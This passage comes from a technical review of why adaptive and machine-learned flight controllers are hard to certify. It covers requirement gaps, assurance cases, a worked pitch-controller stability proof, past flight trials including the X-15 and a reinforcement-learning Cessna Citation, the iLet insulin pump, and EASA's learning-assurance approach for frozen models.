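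MCAS, the function involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down at high angles of attack in manual flight. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its command limit to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. According to Bellamy's (2019) summary of the Indonesian investigation, the hazard analysis graded an unintended MCAS command as "major", so Boeing did not have to analyze it further. Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter the command with the trim controls or the cut-out switches. The first crash, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. The investigators found, in extracts published by World of Aviation, that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Based on those assumptions, a design that relied on one sensor had "met all certification requirements".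 The FAA (2022) later listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the trim as safety issues.

In both cases, somebody could have written the missing requirement. The project knew Ariane 5's planned trajectory, and engineers know that sensors fail. But a main reason to want an adaptive flight controller is to handle damage that nobody can describe in advance. If an aircraft loses part of a wing, the pitch limiter still acts only above 12 degrees, although the damaged wing may stall at 9. Engineers cannot specify the right limit beforehand because they do not know what damage will occur.

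Rushby describes the requirements of fully adaptive systems as intentionally incomplete, because the controller has to learn some of its behaviour in flight. DO-178B requires a complete specification of the expected behaviour, so he sees no clear way for such a system to comply.

### Requiring properties instead of outputs

Wilkinson and colleagues propose that engineers specify properties the controlled aircraft must have, instead of particular controller outputs. A requirement that any pitching motion must die away within a stated time can apply to both aircraft A and aircraft B from the earlier example, whereas a requirement for 5 degrees of elevator at a pitch rate of 2 degrees per second would suit only aircraft B. They note that the aviation guidance treats a requirement as valid only if there is a way to verify it. A requirement such as "The controller shall cope with damage" would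 not be valid under that guidance.

One proposal sets five safety objectives for an example adaptive controller. During development, engineers must prove that the adaptation is stable and converges. They record the proof's assumptions, such as linear aircraft dynamics, and set limits on the operating conditions, the learned gains and the convergence time. They also specify how the system should recover if an assumption proves false or a limit is exceeded in flight.

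Stability and convergence must then hold during operation. Suggested techniques include limits on the gains and inputs, a measure of how far a neural network's weights have settled, and a tool that predicts regions of instability so the controller can avoid them. Run-time monitors check the assumptions and trigger recovery.

The adaptive algorithm must also take control only when appropriate, for example when the aircraft's health-monitoring system reports a failure. Here too, someone has to specify in advance which situations are abnormal. Rushby cites a 1997 Airbus A300 flight on which an automatic check treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the flight displays. The roll rate was real, and the pilots lost their displays while trying to recover from an upset.

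Switching the adaptation on or off must not disturb the aircraft dangerously. Suppose aircraft B is pitching at 2 degrees per second when its program replaces a gain of −1.0 with −2.5. The elevator command jumps from −2 to −5 degrees in one cycle. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a fader, which gradually changes from one controller to the other. If it spreads the change in gain over two seconds, the elevator moves smoothly, but the damping increases more slowly. In the simplified model, 83% of the disturbance remains after half a second, compared with 22% after an immediate switch.

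The last objective is that the controller must not learn from noise or drift away from good gains during quiet flight. A dead zone helps to prevent both. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest letting the controller learn before it takes over, so that it does not need test signals afterwards. The dead zone limits this learning because much of a flight is quiet, and anything the controller does learn before damage occurs describes the intact aircraft.

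### A convergence requirement and its proof

Wilkinson and colleagues call for a maximum convergence time but do not suggest a figure. They write that the tracking error should converge to approximately zero in "infinite time", which is probably a misprint for "in finite time". The difference matters because the earlier Lyapunov proof shows that the error eventually vanishes but does not limit how long that takes.

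For the pitch controller, a requirement with a deadline might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> P-1: If a gust leaves the aircraft pitching at up to 5 degrees per second and the pilot gives no command, the pitch rate shall fall below 0.5 degrees per second within 3 seconds and stay there.

The reference model is at rest, so the pitch rate is also the tracking error. With the limits from the earlier stability example (*a* at least −2, *b* = 2 and *k*_y at or below −1.5), −*a* + *b* *k*_y is never greater than −1. A disturbance therefore dies away at least as fast as this:

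|*y*(*t*)| ≤ |*y*(0)| e^(−*t*).

The pitch rate falls to a tenth of its starting value within ln 10 seconds (about 2.3 seconds), so the controller meets P-1. The proof holds for every permitted gain, even if the gain keeps changing. Rushby suggests this kind of proof for a controller that adapts all the time, because learning then affects the controller's performance but not its safety.

The proof depends on several assumptions about the aircraft:

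- The aircraft is no more unstable than *a* = −2. At *a* = −3, the weakest permitted gain would leave a disturbance undamped.
- The elevator keeps nearly all its effectiveness. Meeting the deadline with the weakest gain requires 1.5*b* − 2 ≥ (ln 10)/3, or *b* ≥ 1.85, so the proof fails if the elevator loses more than about 8% of its effectiveness.
- The elevator can move as far as the program commands. If it could move only 5 degrees, it would just balance the instability of aircraft B at 5 degrees per second, and the motion would not die away.
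- There is no lag or sensor noise, and no second gust arrives during the three seconds.
- The program updates its output continuously. Since a real program works in cycles, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a model that does the same.

Engineers could cover more damage by requiring stronger gains. With *k*_y at or below −4, the proof would hold even if the elevator lost half its effectiveness. But aircraft A needs a gain of only −1.0, which even the limit of −1.5 rules out. Lag in a real aircraft also restricts how strong the gain can be.

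P-1 also does not cover where the nose ends up. An aircraft that only just stays within the bound could pitch through almost 5 degrees before settling, which might stall a wing already close to its limit. Another requirement has to prevent that, and writing it may reveal the need for more. Wilkinson and colleagues describe this as an iterative process with "no known stopping criteria that can reliably determine completeness".

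### Better requirements or an explicit safety argument

Wilkinson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the regulatory framework needs "no major change". Engineers would build a structured safety case, derive the system requirements from it, and then verify the software under DO-178C and its supplements, relying more on analysis and less on testing. They admit that some of the tools do not exist yet, including those for showing that the compiled code meets its requirements and time limits.

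In *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) considers it unproductive to treat a neural network as just another way of implementing software and try to apply DO-178B to it. He argues that standards usually specify the evidence an applicant must produce, but don't state what that evidence is meant to prove or why it does so. He proposes an assurance case, which he calls a safety case, in which the applicant sets out the safety claims, the evidence and the argument connecting them. Independent assessors then evaluate all three. British standards for air traffic management and defence already took this approach when he wrote.

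Part of such an argument can take the form of a theorem,

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C,

which means that system S satisfies claim C if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. In the pitch example, C is P-1, S is the controller with its gain limit, and the assumptions are those in the list above. Analysts then ask what supports each assumption and what would happen if it were false.

An assurance case might have helped with Ariane 5. The project partners had protected only some of the program's number conversions against errors, because they believed the values in the others could not grow too large. Lions found that the volume of documentation had hidden this assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. An assurance case should have stated the assumption and given the evidence for it. It is less clear that one would have prevented the MCAS accidents. The assumption about pilots was part of the hazard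 analysis and agreed with industry guidelines, so assessors might have accepted it in an assurance case too.

Rushby acknowledges that a large argument can look plausible and still contain a flaw, whereas DO-178B at least sets a minimum standard. He suggests checking the logic with automated tools. In his example, two computers perform the same calculation and a checker compares their outputs. The tool kept finding ways for the design to fail until he had added three assumptions, including that two faulty computers never give the same output. But a tool can only find problems that its model can represent, and Rushby notes that his could not represent a shared power supply that causes the same error in both computers.

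Both positions call for explicit assumptions, formal proof and a safety case. Rushby (2008) writes in *Runtime Certification* that adaptive systems require an overhaul of the basic framework, but elsewhere he calls his approach compatible with aviation practice, in which applicants already propose how they will show compliance. The positions differ mainly in how to assess the software. Wilkinson and colleagues would derive requirements from the safety case and then have engineers show that the code meets them. Rushby would extend the safety analysis into the software and ask whether its behaviour is safe, instead of whether it matches a specification.

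### The damaged aircraft

Suppose a collision halves the elevator's effectiveness on aircraft B, so that *b* falls from 2 to 1. With the weakest permitted gain, a disturbance now doubles about every 1.4 seconds. The controller may learn a gain strong enough to stop this growth, but the proof of P-1 no longer applies, and nobody has shown that the controller will learn in time. In Wilkinson and colleagues' approach, a monitor should detect the broken assumption and start a recovery. That may mean returning to a conventional controller, which the engineers designed for an intact aircraft.

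Engineers could try to include damage in the assumptions, but Rushby thinks it almost impossible to state useful ones. The assumptions would have to allow for the loss of any part of any flight surface, and whether the part came off cleanly or is still flapping. He concludes that engineers may as well assume the aircraft is undamaged. Tiwari's *Formally Analyzing Adaptive Flight Control* also lists the unknown aircraft model and unknown assumptions among the challenges of verifying these controllers.

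An assurance case could instead argue that the aircraft will crash unless the adaptive controller saves it. Rushby suggests that a regulator might then be less strict about the controller, but would be extremely concerned about the mechanism that switches it on, because the controller should stay off on nearly every flight.

An example with invented figures shows how reliable the switch would have to be. Suppose one flight in 10 million suffers damage that would be fatal without the adaptive controller, which saves half of those aircraft and so prevents 5 × 10⁻⁸ losses per flight. If one mistaken activation in ten destroys a healthy aircraft, the system causes more losses than it prevents once mistaken activations exceed one in 2 million flights. A regulator would want a much lower rate.

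In his slides on adaptive controls, Rushby writes that he considers an automatic switch impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one. He also questions the need for adaptive control. Its supporters often cite the crashes of a DC-10 at Sioux City, after it lost all its hydraulics, and of a 737 near Pittsburgh, after its rudder moved fully to one side. Rushby thinks a better aircraft would be preferable in both cases.

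Neither approach, therefore, can supply a requirement that covers arbitrary damage. With an assurance case, the applicant can at least argue openly that an unproven controller is better than none, and the regulator can reject that argument. Property requirements are more useful when the controller only tunes an intact aircraft, because engineers can bound the likely differences in weight and balance. Rushby also finds adaptive control more attractive for such tuning, provided that a conventional controller keeps it within safe limits.

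### When the requirements themselves must change

An adaptive system may also change until its original requirements no longer fit it. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) set out a research agenda for autonomous systems, including those that can adapt and change their function over time. They observe that in most conventional processes, engineers are expected to define fixed, complete requirements before operation begins. One of their examples is a drone that learns to make perched landings in uncertain wind. They ask, but do not answer, how to specify what a drone should do in situations beyond the limits of its training. They also call for new standards that would let certification continue during operation.

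Engineers who revise a specification need to know how the revision changes the system's behaviour, and Abeywickrama and colleagues doubt that comparing the old and new texts will be enough. For example, relaxing the gain limit from −1.5 to −1.2 would change only one digit, but it would raise the guaranteed settling time in the proof of P-1 from 2.3 to 5.8 seconds, and the controller could then miss its deadline.

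Other gaps arise because people fill in missing information without noticing. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a specification for a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A tool that generates controllers from specifications would report that no controller could satisfy it, because the specification omits the assumption that walls cannot move. Adding that assumption solves the problem. Researchers are also developing partial models, in which engineers mark where a specification is incomplete so that the analysis can take this into account. Engineers still have to recognise a gap before they can mark it.

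Abeywickrama and colleagues note that requirements for safety-critical autonomous systems are often vague or flexible, which makes them hard to verify. Engineers can make a flexible requirement checkable by stating in advance when it may relax and by how much. For example, P-1 could allow 10 seconds instead of 3 if the aircraft detects elevator damage, while a limit on wing load stays fixed. A false detection would then permit slower damping on a healthy aircraft. With the longer deadline and the gain limit still at −1.5, the proof would hold for a loss of up to about 26% of the elevator's effectiveness instead of 8%. Once the loss reaches a third, no deadline is long enough, because the weakest permitted gain no longer damps the motion.

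## What happened when adaptive controllers were flown or put into service?

Engineers have flown adaptive controllers since the early 1960s, nearly always on research aircraft with a test crew and conventional backup controls. NASA, an air force or a research institute judged each series of flights safe enough to attempt, which is a much narrower finding than a civil certificate. Two adaptive controllers have entered routine use, one in a guided bomb and one in an insulin pump.

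### The X-15 and a gain that stayed too high

The X-15 was a rocket-powered aircraft that NASA and the US military flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight but a powerful effect a few minutes later, so no single gain suited both conditions. Honeywell's MH-96 controller, fitted to the third aircraft, adjusted its gains without measuring airspeed or altitude. It raised each gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it if the oscillation grew and raised it if the oscillation faded. In conventional terms, it was designed to operate with a gain margin close to 1.

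On 15 November 1967, on the aircraft's 65th flight, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading near its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, and the pilot, Michael Adams, steered it further off. It entered a spin at about Mach 5. Adams recovered at around 118,000 feet, in a steep dive, but a rapid pitching oscillation then began. The MH-96 should have lowered its pitch gain as the air thickened, but the oscillation prevented it. By about 62,000 feet, where the air is roughly 15 times as dense as at 118,000, the loads had passed 15 g and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

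The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical fault adding to the pilot's workload. The instrument could show either of two quantities on the same needle, and Adams had apparently mistaken one for the other. The board blamed the MH-96 for the break-up that followed. The board's two main recommendations were to display the aircraft's heading in the control room and to screen pilots for vertigo, and neither concerned the adaptation law.

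The MH-96 failed in a condition its designers had not planned for, after a spin that no X-15 had entered at that speed before. Its 64 earlier flights gave little warning. Even if all of them had been trouble-free, they would have shown with 99% confidence only that the chance of failure was below about 7% per flight. In 2010, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky revisited the accident and reported simulations in which a modern adaptive controller, designed with a stability proof, kept the aircraft under control. However, they knew from the accident which upset to simulate, an advantage the engineers of 1967 did not have.

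### Simulated damage on the F-15 and F/A-18

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, flown on a modified F-15 in the 2000s, was meant for damaged aircraft. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues) describes a neural network that adds commands to those of a conventional controller when a control surface fails. The network's weights changed in flight. NASA approved the flights through its own safety reviews, and the pilot could switch back to the aircraft's ordinary controls.

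The evidence came partly from simulation. *A Flight Test Demonstration of On-line Neural Network Applications*, by Soares and Burken, compares the flight data with the output of verification tools the project had built in Matlab and Simulink. The project also tried a tool that uses the variance of the network's weights to estimate how well the network is working at each moment. In Jacklin's 2006 slides, the tool's confidence estimate is high and the control errors are small after a 2-degree failure of the left stabilator, one of the two moving halves of the horizontal tail. The tool can be used in flight because it does not need the correct weights for comparison, but weights that have settled can still be wrong.

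To imitate damage, the engineers froze one stabilator by software and asked pilots to fly in close formation, with the adaptation on and off. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) found that adaptation generally improved the pitch response. In roll, however, it tended to produce pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late and amplify the motion they are meant to stop. Pilots also adjust to a damaged aircraft, so the pilot and the controller were both changing at once. The stability proof for the simple pitch controller does not account for the pilot's adjustment, because it treats the pilot's command as an outside signal.

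NASA's next trials, on an F/A-18, tested how simple an adaptive controller could be. The engineers added three versions of model reference adaptive control to a conventional controller. The simplest had one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll, the second had the same parameters with a more elaborate adaptation law, and the third had another parameter in each axis. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues reported in 2011 that, when a failure made roll commands disturb the pitch, pilots' ratings improved from the middle band of the handling scale with the conventional controller to the best band with the most complex adaptive one. Each addition generally improved performance but also increased the expected work of verification, and the researchers left designers to decide how much complexity was justified.

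These trials measured how the aircraft handled after a known failure, which the engineers could cancel at any moment. They did not measure how often the adaptation would harm a healthy aircraft, which would be a regulator's main concern.

### L1 control on a model and on a Learjet

L1 adaptive control, which filters the learned correction before it reaches the actuators, first flew for NASA on AirSTAR. AirSTAR was a remotely piloted, jet-powered model of an airliner at 5.5% scale. In 2010, researchers artificially reduced the model's stability and flew it at high angles of attack, near and beyond the stall. The adaptive controller kept it flyable without a conventional controller underneath. Engineers can use a small model to test conditions too dangerous to try with people on board. But the model responds faster than the full-size aircraft and has different actuators and delays, so margins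 measured on it do not carry over directly to the full-size aircraft.

In 2015, the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew an L1 controller on Calspan's piloted Learjet, whose computers can make it handle like a different aircraft. Test pilots evaluated the controller with normal and degraded dynamics. The researchers reported that handling stayed more consistent with the adaptation than without it. As with the F-15, the case for allowing the flight did not depend on the adaptive controller working, because if it failed, a safety pilot could take over with the Learjet's own controls.

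### A guided bomb in production

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one by adding satellite navigation and a tail with movable fins. Its manufacturer, Boeing, tested an autopilot that adds an adaptive correction to a conventional control law. Boeing later put such an autopilot into production for the laser-guided 500-pound version, whose extra nose sensor changes the airflow over the body. The adaptation reduces the work of measuring the aerodynamics and retuning the gains for each new variant. The customer, the US military, accepts weapons under its own rules, so the controller did not need a civil authority's safety approval.

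Jacklin notes that military users in restricted airspace may tolerate some failures of adaptive software if they are not too frequent, whereas civil users cannot. A bomb that misses because its autopilot learned incorrectly is a serious failure, but the bomb carries nobody and is meant to be destroyed in use.

JDAM also avoids much of the problem of learned states. Each bomb starts from the same parameters and flies once, typically for a minute or so, so slow parameter drift has little time to develop. A test drop therefore covers the controller's entire working life, and the results of many drops can be pooled if the release conditions are representative. Neither would be true of an airliner's controller that kept learning for 20 years.

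### Reinforcement learning on a Cessna Citation

In the most fully documented recent trial, held in the Netherlands, researchers from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology flew a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engined business jet, with a controller that learned to fly it from data it collected in flight. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) say they believe this was the first flight of online reinforcement learning on an aircraft in the European certification class for large aeroplanes.

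The method is called incremental approximate dynamic programming. It has three parts:

- Model learning estimates, 1,000 times a second, how the aircraft's motion responds to small changes. In the equation Δx(next) = *F*Δx + *G*Δδ, x is the measured motion, δ is the control deflection, *F* describes how the motion develops by itself and *G* describes the effect of the control.
- Controller training estimates the total future cost of being in a given state, counting both tracking error and control effort. It assumes that this cost is a quadratic function of the state, with coefficients in a matrix *P*, and updates *P* 20 times a second.
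- The controller then picks the change in deflection that makes the estimated cost smallest.

With one measurement and one control surface, the last step reduces to

Δδ = −[*R*δ + γ*PG*(x + *F*Δx)] / (*R* + γ*PG*²),

where x is now the error to be removed, *R* is the penalty on control effort and γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. The engineers fixed these formulas and settings beforehand. *F*, *G* and *P* changed in flight.

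With the published settings, each new measurement multiplies the weight of all earlier ones in the model by about 0.996, so at 1,000 updates a second a measurement keeps little more than a third of its weight after a quarter of a second. The effect of old gusts therefore fades quickly, unlike in the simple pitch controller, whose gain is a running total. But this also means that noise in the last fraction of a second can strongly affect *G*.

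### What allowed the Citation flights to go ahead

The research aircraft and its experimental fly-by-wire system, which turns electronic commands into movements of the control surfaces, both meet the European rules for large aeroplanes. The learning controller had no such approval. The researchers describe their own clearance process but do not name an authority that accepted the adaptation.

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) list 15 design specifications in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* and checked 11 of them. A regulator would ask early on about the other four: rejection of turbulence and wind, acceptable response (error, rise time and overshoot), tolerance of an engine failure, and handling qualities.

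To make the controller robust, the engineers used a genetic algorithm to search simulations for the combination of modelling errors that made tracking worst, then retuned the controller against that case. They varied elevator effectiveness by up to 10% and the centre of gravity by up to 5 centimetres lengthways. These ranges are sensible for an intact Citation but far smaller than the changes that would result from the damage that motivates the research. The team had also planned to run the flight computer against a simulated aircraft, but could not connect the aircraft model in time, so the ground tests used the real aircraft while it was stationary.

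The controller started each trial with no learned parameters, and the researchers describe it as having no prior knowledge of the aircraft. But the engineers had tuned its settings on a detailed simulation of the same Citation. They made one setting, the weight on tracking error, vary with dynamic pressure because simulated tracking was worse at low speed.

In flight, the controller handled one axis at a time, pitch or roll, while the other surfaces stayed at their trimmed positions. It followed automatically generated commands, with no pilot input. One engineer could disengage or reset it from a laptop, and another watched a display that compared the learned model's predictions with the measured motion. The team first flew model learning alone and analyzed the data on the ground, then added controller training, and only afterwards let the trained controller follow commands.

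### Thirty-six trials

The team flew 36 trials over three campaigns, at speeds of 91 to 106 metres a second and altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 metres. It marked seven as failures.

| Campaign | What the team tried | Trials | Marked as failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Learning in sequence: model, then controller, then fixed parameters | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023, first two trials | The same, with shorter learning phases | 2 | 1 |
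| August 2023, remaining trials | Continuous learning, including with landing gear or flaps extended | 11 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Repeats, and changes of configuration during learning | 15 | 2 |

The marks record the researchers' judgement of whether the response met the design specifications, and the papers give no numerical threshold. The first trial passed despite an oscillating response, and its model's predictions converged. A later roll trial, which had both oscillation and large prediction errors, failed.

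In the first successful trial, the elevator made a set pattern of movements for 20 seconds while the program estimated a model of the aircraft. The controller trained for the next 40 seconds, then tracked pitch-rate commands for another 40 with its parameters fixed. In the trials immediately before and after this one, the program estimated *G* with the wrong sign, held those values constant and trained the controller on them. In one of those two trials, an abnormal elevator command put the aircraft into what the researchers call an off-nominal flight condition.

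If the controller learns the wrong sign for *G*, the formula gives a command in the wrong direction. Suppose the true *G* is −0.5, γ is 0.4, *P* is 50, *R* is 1, the error is 1, and the control and the motion start from rest (all figures but γ and *R* are invented). The correct command is +1.67, which reduces the error to 0.17. With *G* learned as +0.5, the command is −1.67, and the error grows to 1.83. The wrong model also made *P* lose the property that keeps every estimated cost positive, so the controller could no longer be sure of finding a true minimum.

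Before the flights, the team had checked on the ground that the controller's commands had the right signs. That check was sound for the wiring and the code, but the error arose later, in a value the controller learned. Konatala and colleagues suspect that sensor noise and delay caused it. The angle-of-attack reading arrives about 100 milliseconds late, or 100 updates behind, while the rotation rates arrive after 15 milliseconds. The suggested remedies are to update the model less often or to penalize estimates with the wrong sign. The second would build in knowledge of the intact aircraft, which would be wrong if damage reversed a control.

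All three roll trials with learning in sequence failed. The Citation slowly banks further unless someone corrects it, and in two of the trials it had left level flight before the controller was ready to act. Continuous learning worked better because the program kept revising the model and the controller after taking over, but it still needed 20 to 25 seconds at the start without feedback control. Jacklin and colleagues write that a learning system has to produce useful results within as little as a few seconds to fly an aircraft, so this one would probably be too slow for a pilot whose aircraft had just been damaged.

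These results make it hard to choose between the two methods for certification. Learning in sequence gives engineers a fixed set of parameters to inspect before the controller uses them, and it helped the team find the fault in *G*. The aircraft flew better with continuous learning, but engineers could not inspect the parameters before the controller used them.

### Did the controller adapt to a changed aircraft?

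In August 2023, the pilots lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps and trimmed the aircraft before engaging the controller. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) report in their journal account of these flights, *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, that the controller tracked roll commands in every configuration, with some oscillation at the full 40 degrees of flap. The learned cost matrix differed most between the clean aircraft and full flap, which suggests that the controller had adjusted to the aircraft. But the team reset all parameters between trials, so the controller learned each of four slightly different configurations from scratch and never had to revise what it had learned in another.

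In the December flights, the pilots tested this directly by changing the configuration while the controller was tracking commands and learning. The controller passed when they lowered and raised the landing gear, and in all three trials with 15 degrees of flap. It failed in both trials that went on to 40 degrees. The verification paper shows one of the successful trials in detail, lists the adaptability requirement as validated and does not discuss the two failures. Four successes in six trials are encouraging for a research controller, but the failures put the limit of its adaptation within the range of flap settings that pilots use on an ordinary landing.

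Nobody introduced a failure, such as a stuck surface or a stopped engine, so the trials have not yet tested the controller on what it was built to handle. Later work from Delft on the same aircraft has studied other controller designs. Neumark (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, studied a deep neural network controller and emulated its transfer from simulation to the real Citation. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, developed a hybrid flight control system for the Citation. The December 2023 flights appear to be the latest published ones with the online-learning controller.

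### An insulin controller that learns its user

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the iLet, an automated insulin system from Beta Bionics, in May 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. To set it up, the user enters only a body weight. Every five minutes the software reads a glucose sensor and sets how much insulin the pump delivers, and over days and weeks it adjusts its doses to the user's needs. At meals the user reports whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller instead of counting carbohydrates, and the software learns what dose a usual breakfast requires. Two people with identical pumps will therefore get different doses for the same glucose reading, just as aircraft A and B get different elevator commands.

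Russell and colleagues published the pivotal trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. They assigned 219 people to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor, for 13 weeks. Glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood glucose over some months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual treatment, an adjusted difference of 0.5 percentage points. Time spent at dangerously low glucose did not differ significantly. Severe hypoglycaemia, which requires another person's help, occurred at 17.7 events per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual treatment. There were only about ten events with the iLet and three with usual treatment, too few to establish a difference or rule one out.

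The FDA formally cleared the iLet on the basis of substantial equivalence, meaning that it is as safe and effective as a comparable device already legally on sale. The agency did not announce a general finding that adaptive controllers are acceptable. Several features of the iLet made its adaptation easier to approve than a flight controller's. Its adaptation law is fixed, and limits in the pump cap the doses. Insulin acts over hours, so the user usually has time to respond to an alarm by eating sugar or disconnecting the pump. Most importantly, the trial tested the system while it was adapting, in hundreds of people, and compared their outcomes with those under the treatment they would otherwise have had.

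That comparison would not satisfy an aviation regulator. The iLet group accumulated about 480,000 hours of use. Even with no severe events, those hours could only have shown a rate below about one in 100,000 per hour, the figure associated with Level C software. The rate for a Level A function must be 10,000 times lower. Medicine can accept weaker evidence because type 1 diabetes is already dangerous and every existing treatment causes some severe hypoglycaemia. In aviation, the alternative to an adaptive flight controller is a conventional one with an excellent record. The trial result is also an average over people and their learning histories. It supports prescribing the iLet to a new patient who resembles the participants, but does not establish that the doses learned by a particular pump are safe.

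### Has a civil aircraft been certified since?

In 2008, Jacklin wrote that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for use in the national airspace. Konatala and colleagues repeated this in June 2024, but they relied on two sources from 1992 and 2005 rather than a new check. The published accounts of the flight trials and the later Delft theses do not report a certified system either.

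This evidence comes from the research literature, not from a review of every approval by the FAA, EASA and other authorities. Such a review would be difficult because the public data sheets for aircraft types list engines, weights and operating limits but rarely describe control algorithms. A manufacturer could also have obtained approval for a minor adaptive function without publishing it. An online-learning controller with authority over an airliner's main control surfaces would be much harder to overlook, because the regulator would probably have had to issue special conditions, which authorities normally publish.

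## Does freezing the learned component solve the problem?

Regulators can avoid many of the difficulties of adaptive controllers by approving only frozen models, which stop learning before they enter service, as the fuel-level network described earlier does. Most aviation guidance on machine learning starts with frozen models, including EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, which sets objectives for systems that assist people or work alongside them.

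### What freezing restores

Freezing restores two of the four assumptions that let past evidence apply to future service: the program in service is the one the engineers examined, and it behaves repeatably. The parameters become a file of constants, so an inspector can confirm that every aircraft carries the same model. Testers have to vary only the inputs, and engineers can again add up failure-free hours from different aircraft. Any change to the parameters creates a new version, which goes through ordinary change control. Similarly, in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from the committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, a deployed model is treated as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

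Fixed parameters alone do not guarantee repeatability. Some networks feed part of one cycle's result into the next, so their output depends on earlier inputs even though the weights never change. Engineers have to limit that memory, as they do for the averaging in the pitch limiter. EASA also warns that graphics processors and other AI accelerators can have non-deterministic pipelining, which existing hardware guidance does not cover.

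The assumptions about requirements and environment are harder to support for a frozen model than for a conventional program, because engineers derive the model's behaviour from examples instead of writing it down.

### Full coverage of a two-neuron network

Suppose the engineers want the pitch limiter to come in gradually. They train a network to turn the angle of attack into a limit on the nose-up pitch rate. The limit should be 6 degrees per second up to an angle of 10 degrees, fall steadily to 2 at an angle of 12, and stay there. (The figures are invented, and the example ignores airspeed.)

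A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such neurons can do the whole job:

`relu(x): if x > 0 then return x else return 0`

`h1 := relu(alpha - 10);`

`h2 := relu(alpha - 12);`

`limit := 6 - 2 * h1 + 2 * h2;`

A single test at 11 degrees runs every line. The first call to `relu` receives 1 and the second receives −1, so the program's only decision is true for the first and false for the second. Because that decision has one condition, the test also achieves MC/DC, the Level A coverage criterion. The output is 4, as required.

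The table compares the intended network with two faulty ones that training might produce. In the first, the weight on the second neuron is 1 instead of 2. In the second, the neurons switch on at 9 and 11 degrees instead of 10 and 12.

| Angle of attack | Intended limit | Wrong weight | Wrong switching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
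| 16 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The network with the wrong weight passes the test at 11 degrees with full line coverage, but at 16 degrees it would force the nose down at 2 degrees per second. Counting active neurons instead of lines of code also misses errors. A test at 16 degrees activates both neurons, and the network with the wrong switching points passes it, although it starts limiting the pilot a degree too early.

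Larger networks behave the same way. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage. A network's errors are in its weights, not in untested branches that a coverage tool could reveal.

Those numbers also have no clear link to the requirements. An engineer can trace all four lines of code to the requirement for a gradual limit, but that trace would be the same for the faulty networks. Individual weights don't correspond to particular requirements either. If training doubled the numbers inside the first neuron and halved its weight in the last line, the network would give the same limits. An engineer can work out what two neurons do, but not what each of a million weights is for. In its slides, the SAE and EUROCAE committee describes this as a gap in current certification, because a low-level design that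 the machine develops is not directly traceable to functional needs. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, attributes the shortcomings of DO-178 and similar standards to the same shift from requirements to data.

### Defining the domain and the data

EASA replaces the missing evidence with learning assurance. This is planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and works on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA draws the process as a W, made of two Vs. The first V covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained model, and the second covers building that model into the aircraft's computer and verifying it there. Conventional requirements and safety analysis still apply to the whole system.

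The engineers first define the operating domain, the conditions in which the system must work. They then refine it into an operational design domain for the learned component, which lists each parameter and its range. For the limiter, the parameters might include angle of attack, airspeed, slat position and sensor noise. Some ranges depend on others, because an aircraft can't hold a large angle of attack at high speed without overloading its wings. The engineers also identify unusual combinations of values at the edges of the domain and specify how the system should detect inputs outside it. Specialists review whether the parameters and ranges are correct and complete.

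According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft, EASA calls this domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot show which rule produced an output, but they can show that it occurred within the declared conditions. The proxy is weaker than traceability because an output can be wrong even within those conditions. It also doesn't solve the old problem of completeness. If ice on the wing isn't listed as a parameter, nobody will check whether the data include it.

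The data requirements come next and cover accuracy, resolution, origin, protection against corruption, and how people label each example with the right answer. For the limiter, somebody has to decide what the limit should have been at each recorded moment. The labelling rules therefore specify much of what requirement H-12 specified for the original limiter, and a systematic labelling error has the same effect as a wrong requirement.

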